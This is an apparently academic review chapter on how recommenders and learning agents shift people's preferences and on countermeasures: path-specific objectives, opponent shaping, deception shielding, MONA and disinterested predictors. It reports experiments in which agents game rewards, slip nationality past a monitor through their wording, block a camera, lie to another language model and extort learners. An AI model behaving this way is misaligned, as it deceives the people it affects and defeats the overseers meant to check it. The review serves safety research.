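Random recommendations and inaction are also both used as stand-ins for how people would change if a platform left them alone. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* starts from an ideal user who knows all the available content and fully controls how their own preferences develop. No such users exist to provide data, so the paper substitutes users who receive random recommendations and calls the resulting changes in their preferences "natural preference shifts".

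Even in the paper's own simulation, this substitute, a random feed, shifts users' preferences. The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them into one narrow region of possible preferences. Under random recommendations they stayed more spread out but drifted towards the opposite region. A random feed also depends on the pool it draws from. If it draws from all uploads equally, a producer can double their exposure by uploading twice as much, and the "natural" user will see a lot of whatever is cheapest to make.

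The researchers then trained a recommender on the equally weighted sum of three engagement scores. These measured engagement by the preferences users actually developed, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The table compares this recommender with one trained on engagement alone, with results averaged over 1,000 simulated users' histories.

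| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Those users actually developed | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Engagement fell by about 30%, but the recommendations now suited both users' initial preferences and the ones they might otherwise have developed. The improvement remained when the researchers trained against a model of users learned from past clicks, with sums of 15.52 and 3.36. This method lies between a penalty and a path-specific objective. Two of its terms use imputed preferences, but the third uses real ones, so the recommender can still benefit from shifting users' real preferences if the gain in that term is large enough.

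Carroll and colleagues use a system that does nothing as their baseline, but they acknowledge that this can be hard to define in practice and recommend particular caution when it is. Their more basic objection is that choosing whose preferences to use is a value judgement that cannot be settled mathematically. They show that the story of Bob and the conspiracy theories can be retold, with the same states and rewards, so that the influence seems welcome. For instance, Bob might hate exercise until somebody gets him to take it up. A default of doing nothing protects Bob's original preferences in both stories, though many people would want it to do so only in the conspiracy story.

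In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant had never existed, habit and advertising would still have shaped what she wanted. A default of inaction therefore treats the advertisers' influence as part of the natural course of Alice's preferences and excludes only the assistant's influence.

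The choice is still not arbitrary, because the designer can state whose influence the default leaves in place and check whether another reasonable default would change the decision. In the table of four defaults, random posts and the editor's selection imply different moods but lead to the same choice. The designer would have to settle the value judgement only when choosing between one of these and a default that favours outrage.

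### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues compared their three baselines in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, keeping its 10 user types, 10 article types and 20 environments. Each environment has its own recommender, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. At each of 2,000 steps, the simulator draws 10 users, favouring types that are more loyal to the service. The recommender picks an article type for each user, who clicks with a probability equal to their interest in it. Each click increases the loyalty of that user's type.

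The experimenters treated users' interests as delicate but left loyalty alone, on the view that a service may try to win loyalty by being good. When they scored recommenders to decide which ones to copy, they replaced the users' current interests with imputed ones:

- The fixed-state baseline used each user type's interests at the start.
- The state baseline assumed that each user type's favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step.
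- The policy baseline simulated the interests that would have developed if the recommender had picked articles uniformly at random.

Over 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in users' interests, measured by the cosine distance between their initial and current interests. Compared with ordinary training, removing the incentive had little effect on accuracy, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as the experimenters intended.

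Users' interests drifted under every method, including random recommendations, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes their interests faster because it keeps showing them the same topics. The path-specific objective removed the reward for causing drift, but the remaining drift is a by-product of predicting well. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of it was harmful, since they did not claim to know how users' preferences ought to change.

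The simulated users also adapt only through their tastes, which respond to exposure. They don't know which algorithm is in use and never withhold a click to improve their feed, and no producers decide what to write. The experiment therefore doesn't test the defaults on people who choose a new rule for how to act when the policy changes.

Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be stable because of such by-products. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files protects the files from accidental deletion, but not from an intruder.

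A single example of ordinary behaviour doing harm shows that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general method of proving that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is plausible for a reward mechanism that designers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from competing sides. They add that stability would fail if the content that most interests someone with a given outlook also happens to radicalise them, because a recommender designed only to interest them would then radicalise them.

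Another agent's strategy is less likely to be stable. Users and producers watch what a platform does and respond deliberately, so an ordinary change to a feed can change their behaviour a lot. A designer who cuts the path through producers' effort has to ask whether good producers would survive a feed that ignores them, and the models of quality collapse give reason to think they might not.

### When a by-product looks like manipulation

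Farquhar and colleagues connect stability with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's 2021 objection that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still shift it systematically if the variable is correlated with reward. Unlike accidental damage, which would vary in direction, a systematic shift may make the agent behave exactly as though it were trying to manipulate someone.

In one example, a program in a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. The game sells a sword and a flashier, more expensive mace that is equally useful. A new player who loses to an expert with a mace will overrate the mace and buy one. The designers want to prevent this, so they treat the player's ranking of the weapons as the delicate state. They still allow the program to benefit from what the player learns about using the weapons.

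| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Equal | Sword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace, with the original ranking imputed | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

The objective requires a prediction for the player in the last row, but the program has data only on players like those in the first two. Among those players, knowledge and ranking always change together, so the program could learn either that players buy the weapon they rank higher or that they buy the weapon they know how to use. If it learned the first, it would predict that the player in the last row sees no difference except price and buys the sword, so it would gain nothing by choosing an opponent with a mace. If it learned the second, it would predict that this player buys the mace, and it would choose the same opponents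 as before.

The researchers who defined the control incentive agreed. They replied that the concept describes what an agent uses as a means to its goal, and that an agent without the incentive can still have influence. They had added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than this suggests, because the counterfactual method might not do what its designers intended.

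Another commenter defended the method with a case where it works. A service suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Cat posts get a click half the time. The first panda post gets a click 40% of the time, but a click converts the user, who then clicks on every later panda post. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average and five cat posts bring about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. When the method imputes the user's original opinion of pandas, the panda posts score only 0.66, so the recommender shows cats. The cut succeeds here because the recommender's model specifies how an unconverted user would respond to each later panda post, whereas the game's program has no such specification.

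The same commenter also suggested cutting the path through the player's knowledge. The program would then gain nothing from teaching players to use a mace, however it explained their purchases. But knowing how to use a weapon is also a legitimate reason to buy it, and each cut leaves the program with fewer ways to earn money. The commenter noted that a designer who kept cutting paths would do better to choose opponents at random.

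More varied data would be a less drastic remedy. The game's designers could teach some new players to use a mace without first having an expert defeat them with one, and see what they buy. If most buy the sword, purchases follow the ranking, and the original cut works. Such a test would be harder to run on a news feed, because what readers learn from an article is often what changes their opinion.

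## What is lost by cutting influence, and methods that need no such baseline

Some agents can earn reward only by influencing someone else, so cutting that influence leaves them with nothing to learn. To show this, Sahbane and colleagues built a second game alongside their war game. A signaller sees a number X, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and a switch Y, which is on one time in ten. The signaller reports a number to a target, who sees only the report and bets on X. The signaller earns a reward when the bet is right. When the switch is on, the signaller earns more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2.

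Suppose a right bet earns the signaller 1, and the wrong bet that it sometimes prefers earns 2. If the target believes every report, an honest signaller earns 1 per round. One that lies whenever the switch is on earns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.

The target does best to believe the reports in either case, since even the liar's reports are right nine times in ten.

A path-specific objective that cuts the arrow from the report to the bet removes the agent's reason to lie and also its reason to tell the truth, because the report has no other route to the reward and every report gets the same score. Changing the baseline doesn't help. If the designer imputes a random guess, every report scores 0.4. If the designer imputes the bet of a target who believes an honest report, that bet is always right, and every report scores 1, whether true or false. The path-specific agent in the experiment learned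 nothing. If such an agent reports at random, the target can only guess and is right a third of the time, which leaves it worse off than it would have been with the lying agent.

Sahbane and colleagues point out that the cut stops an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating with a person, even when it would do so honestly. A narrower restriction, hiding the switch from the signaller, works in this game. Reporting X then earns 1 on average and reporting the next number earns 0.2, so the signaller tells the truth. But this method works only if the designer knows which fact creates the temptation to lie and the agent doesn't need that fact for anything else.

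### Influence through another agent's learning

A teacher also changes what someone learns over many encounters. In research on games, taking this kind of effect into account is called "opponent shaping", even when the other agent is not an adversary. The method began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the rewards they expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁, as if θ₂ will stay where it is. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁ as it will be after the other agent's next learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the size of the step. If the step is small,

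V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.

Differentiating this with respect to θ₁, while treating the last factor as a constant, gives the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term after θ₁ is the direct effect of the agent's policy on its own reward, with step size δ. In the second term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy changes what the other agent learns, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains from that change. Dropping the second term gives an ordinary learner, which in effect uses a held-policy baseline. It still accounts for how the other agent's current policy reacts to its moves, but not for how that policy will change.

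An invented example shows the effect of the second term. A coach gives x hours of help, and a student practises for y hours. The coach's payoff is 2y − x²/2 and the student's is xy − y²/2, so the student learns to practise for as many hours as the coach helps. An ordinary coach's update has only the direct term, which is proportional to −x, so the coach stops helping, the student stops practising, and both end up with payoffs of 0. With the second term and η = 1/2, the coach's update is proportional to 1 − x. The coach settles on one hour, the student does the same, and their payoffs are 1.5 and 0.5.

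Now suppose the coach's attention is so intrusive that each hour of it lowers the student's payoff by an extra 2. The amount of practice that suits the student doesn't change, so both updates and the hours stay the same, but the student's payoff is now −1.5. The second term depends on how the coach can change what the student learns, regardless of whether the student is better off.

### Cooperation and extortion

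Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Defecting adds 1 to an agent's payoff in any round, whatever the other does. The table shows average rewards per round when the agents could compute their gradients exactly.

| Pair of agents | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
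| LOLA agent and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. When a LOLA agent faced an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner earned less than the LOLA agent but more than it would have earned against another ordinary learner. A designer who dropped the second term to protect the ordinary learner would have made both agents worse off.

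The result depends on what each agent assumes about the other. According to *COLA* (2022), a LOLA agent treats its opponent as an ordinary learner even when the opponent is also trying to shape it. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain why two such agents may cooperate anyway. An agent that observes an ordinary learner over many episodes learns to extort it, that is, to push it to cooperate while keeping an unfair share of the gains. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate, and both end up doing so. But agents trained only with other shapers could not escape mutual defection, because they no longer saw anyone learn. LOLA agents that looked many learning steps ahead also did badly against each other, since both kept trying to extort.

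Shaping can also arise without a special term in the update. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that remember the whole episode. Each played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which. The agents learned to identify their opponent and adapt within the episode. This made them open to extortion, and mutual extortion again turned into cooperation. When the researchers revealed the opponent's identity or left out the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. A designer who wants to cut influence through learning therefore has to examine behavior within long episodes as well as the update rule.

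Language models show the same pattern. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy. They then added a shaping term that favours actions that help the other agent if the acting agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the other agent if the acting agent has done badly. The table compares average rewards with and without this term.

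| Game | With the shaping term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 2.96 | 1.00 |
| Dividing items without talking | 111.38 | 83.45 |
| Dividing coins after an exchange of messages | 41.34 | 29.04 |

The trained models mostly resisted greedy opponents but also took advantage of generous ones. In the game without messages, they earned 134 against unconditional cooperators, who earned 102.7. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy behaviour.

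Removing the shaping term doesn't stop deception either. In the game with messages, each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors card, and the winning card makes the coins worth ten times as much to its holder. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The small model sometimes told its opponent that scissors beat rock, which persuaded it to ask for fewer coins. Because the larger model wasn't learning, the small model could influence only its replies within the game.

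Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, show how much the outcome depends on the reward. They trained a small language model to maximise its total reward over five episodes, while its opponent updated after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, compared with 1.00 each for two ordinary learners. In a stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting together but either can safely hunt alone, the same method raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. When they changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper gained most from mutual cooperation, its opponent earned 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because the shaper cooperated and the opponent defected at the new equilibrium.

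A single learning rule can produce both cooperation and exploitation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, searched for a rule that would maximise an agent's reward over its lifetime using only its own experience. After 50 matches against an ordinary learner, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. They then replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the first match onwards. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the cooperation came from how the agent's policy changed over time, not from its final policy alone. Two copies of the agent cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, partly because the agent played 40% of its training lifetimes against itself, with each copy receiving the average of the two rewards.

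The delicate state can be a belief instead of a policy. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes an agent that calculates how its actions will change its opponent's beliefs. Depending on its reward, the agent encourages cooperation, conceals information or causes confusion.

In these games, cutting the path through learning would have protected the opponent that earned 0.10, but the stag hunter would have lost most of its gain from 1.30 to 3.96. The cut makes most sense when the other agent can't retaliate or shape the scored agent in return, which is probably true of one user facing a large platform. It makes less sense between two companies' negotiating programs. Foerster and colleagues argue that artificial agents will need to learn reciprocity to take part in human society. But all the experiments use simple two-player games between programs, so they provide little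 evidence about how often shaping would help or harm people.

### Checking for deception directly

A designer might prefer a method that doesn't depend on what others would have done under a default policy. That baseline may be out of date, have several possible values or be impossible to measure, and even a correct one would not have helped in the informing game. One alternative is to examine the agent's influence and forbid only the harmful kind.

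Sahbane and colleagues do this with shielding, the other method they tried in the war game. The designer starts with a reference policy known to be safe. During training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the policy that earns the most reward and tests it for deception in every possible situation. If the policy passes, it becomes the new reference. The test finds deception if all three of the following hold in any situation:

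- The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision. This means that if the decision were guaranteed anyway, the signaller would be willing to follow the reference policy instead.
- The target believes something false. It acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and it would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false.
- The signaller does not believe the claim.

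In the informing game, a signaller that lies when the switch is on fails this test, because it would have no reason to prefer a false report to a true one if the target were certain to make the wrong bet anyway. Honest reporting passes because the target's belief is true. Shielding therefore found the best honest policy, which earns 1 with the payoffs above.

However, the second condition is also a counterfactual about another agent, since it depends on how the target would have acted on different information. To check it, the designer needs to know the target's rule but doesn't have to imagine a default policy. As in the war game, Sahbane and colleagues keep the target's rule fixed because lies are rare enough that the target keeps believing the signaller.

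This justification depends on how often the signaller has a reason to lie. If the switch were on 60% of the time, a target facing the liar would be right in 40% of rounds if it believed the reports and in 60% if it subtracted one from each. Once the target had learned to subtract one, an honest report would mislead it, and a shield designed for a trusting target would let that report through. The designer could estimate the target's rule again, but the signaller's earlier behaviour would have helped shape that rule.

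The choice of reference policy also matters, especially when an action has direct benefits. The signaller may then prefer the action to the reference for those benefits alone, which makes intent harder to identify. In the informing game, almost any reference leads to the same conclusion about intent, because the report affects the signaller's reward only through the bet. Testing every situation is easy when there are six, as in this game, but a problem described by 30 yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a sample in larger problems, which could miss rare lies. They also don't know whether the method reliably finds good safe policies in general.

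### Leaving the future to an overseer

*MONA* removes later consequences from the agent's training instead of imputing a value for them. At step i, an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses its action to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected sum of later rewards.

A *MONA* agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer recognises each step as useful. It has no reason to learn a plan whose value becomes apparent only when its results come in.

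The agent therefore has no control incentive on later states or rewards, but by the paper's theorem it still has one on the approval itself. If the overseer is a person, the agent can gain by making an action look more promising than it is. The method protects people whom the agent will affect later, but it gives the agent an incentive to influence the overseer's beliefs.

The three experiments used the same rewards for both kinds of learner. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests and for code that passed, but not for thorough tests. The ordinary learner wrote simple tests that were easy to pass. Over ten training runs, it earned more measured reward than the *MONA* agent, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

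In the loan experiment, cash flow predicted the right decision only 70% of the time, so a model that also used nationality could do better. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. Both learners avoided nearly all the penalties, but the ordinary learner still conveyed nationality through its wording, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary learner's reward fell sharply, while the *MONA* agent's hardly changed.

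In the block-pushing test, the ordinary learner obstructed the camera and scored twice, while the *MONA* agent pushed in one block and stopped.

These results show that the method can prevent an agent from setting up its own later rewards. None of the experiments includes another agent that learns, so they don't test what happens when people adapt to the scored agent.

In the informing game, a *MONA* agent acting as the signaller will lie as readily as an ordinary agent if it receives the bet's reward in the same step as its report, because the method doesn't prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step. If the bet comes later, the agent's reward depends on the overseer's approval. An overseer who knows X and values accurate information can approve true reports, so the agent learns to inform the target honestly, but an overseer who doesn't know X can't tell true reports from false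 ones.

The overseer must also predict how others will respond to the action the agent proposes. Nobody has to choose a default policy for this, as they would for a counterfactual baseline, but the prediction can still be wrong. An overseer who expects clients to read a long warning will approve of adding one, and the agent will keep adding it even if every client skips it. If the overseer learns from the results, the agent's past actions can start to influence later approvals, much as the robot that pushed people off a path could change a baseline based on their present behaviour.

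*MONA* lists several sources of approval that differ in how much they depend on outcomes. In the most cautious version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. They can also judge how useful the action will be to the agent, which allows plans they could recognise but not carry out. A prediction market might judge better still, but its traders could notice that a summary secretly conveys nationality and bet that it will earn a high reward, without telling anyone why. Simulating the rest of the task would replace the overseer's forecast with a model of how everyone else behaves, which brings back the difficulty of building a simulator.

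Caution also reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. *MONA* acknowledges that agents trained with its method would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The researchers did not recommend the method for the AI systems of 2025, but expected it to become useful when people can no longer reliably detect how an agent is exploiting its rewards.

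### Predictions made without regard to their effects

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of evidence. Training never rewards or selects a version of the predictor because of what its predictions cause, a condition they call consequence-invariance. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small but don't measure either. The predictor can forecast how people will react to its answers, but training doesn't reward it for steering them. Publishing a forecast can still affect the outcome. If the system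 predicts a fuel shortage, drivers may fill their tanks and cause one, while a forecast of normal supplies may also be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to separate software with explicit criteria that people can inspect. Its designers must still decide which response to bring about, and they need a model of how drivers react to each forecast.
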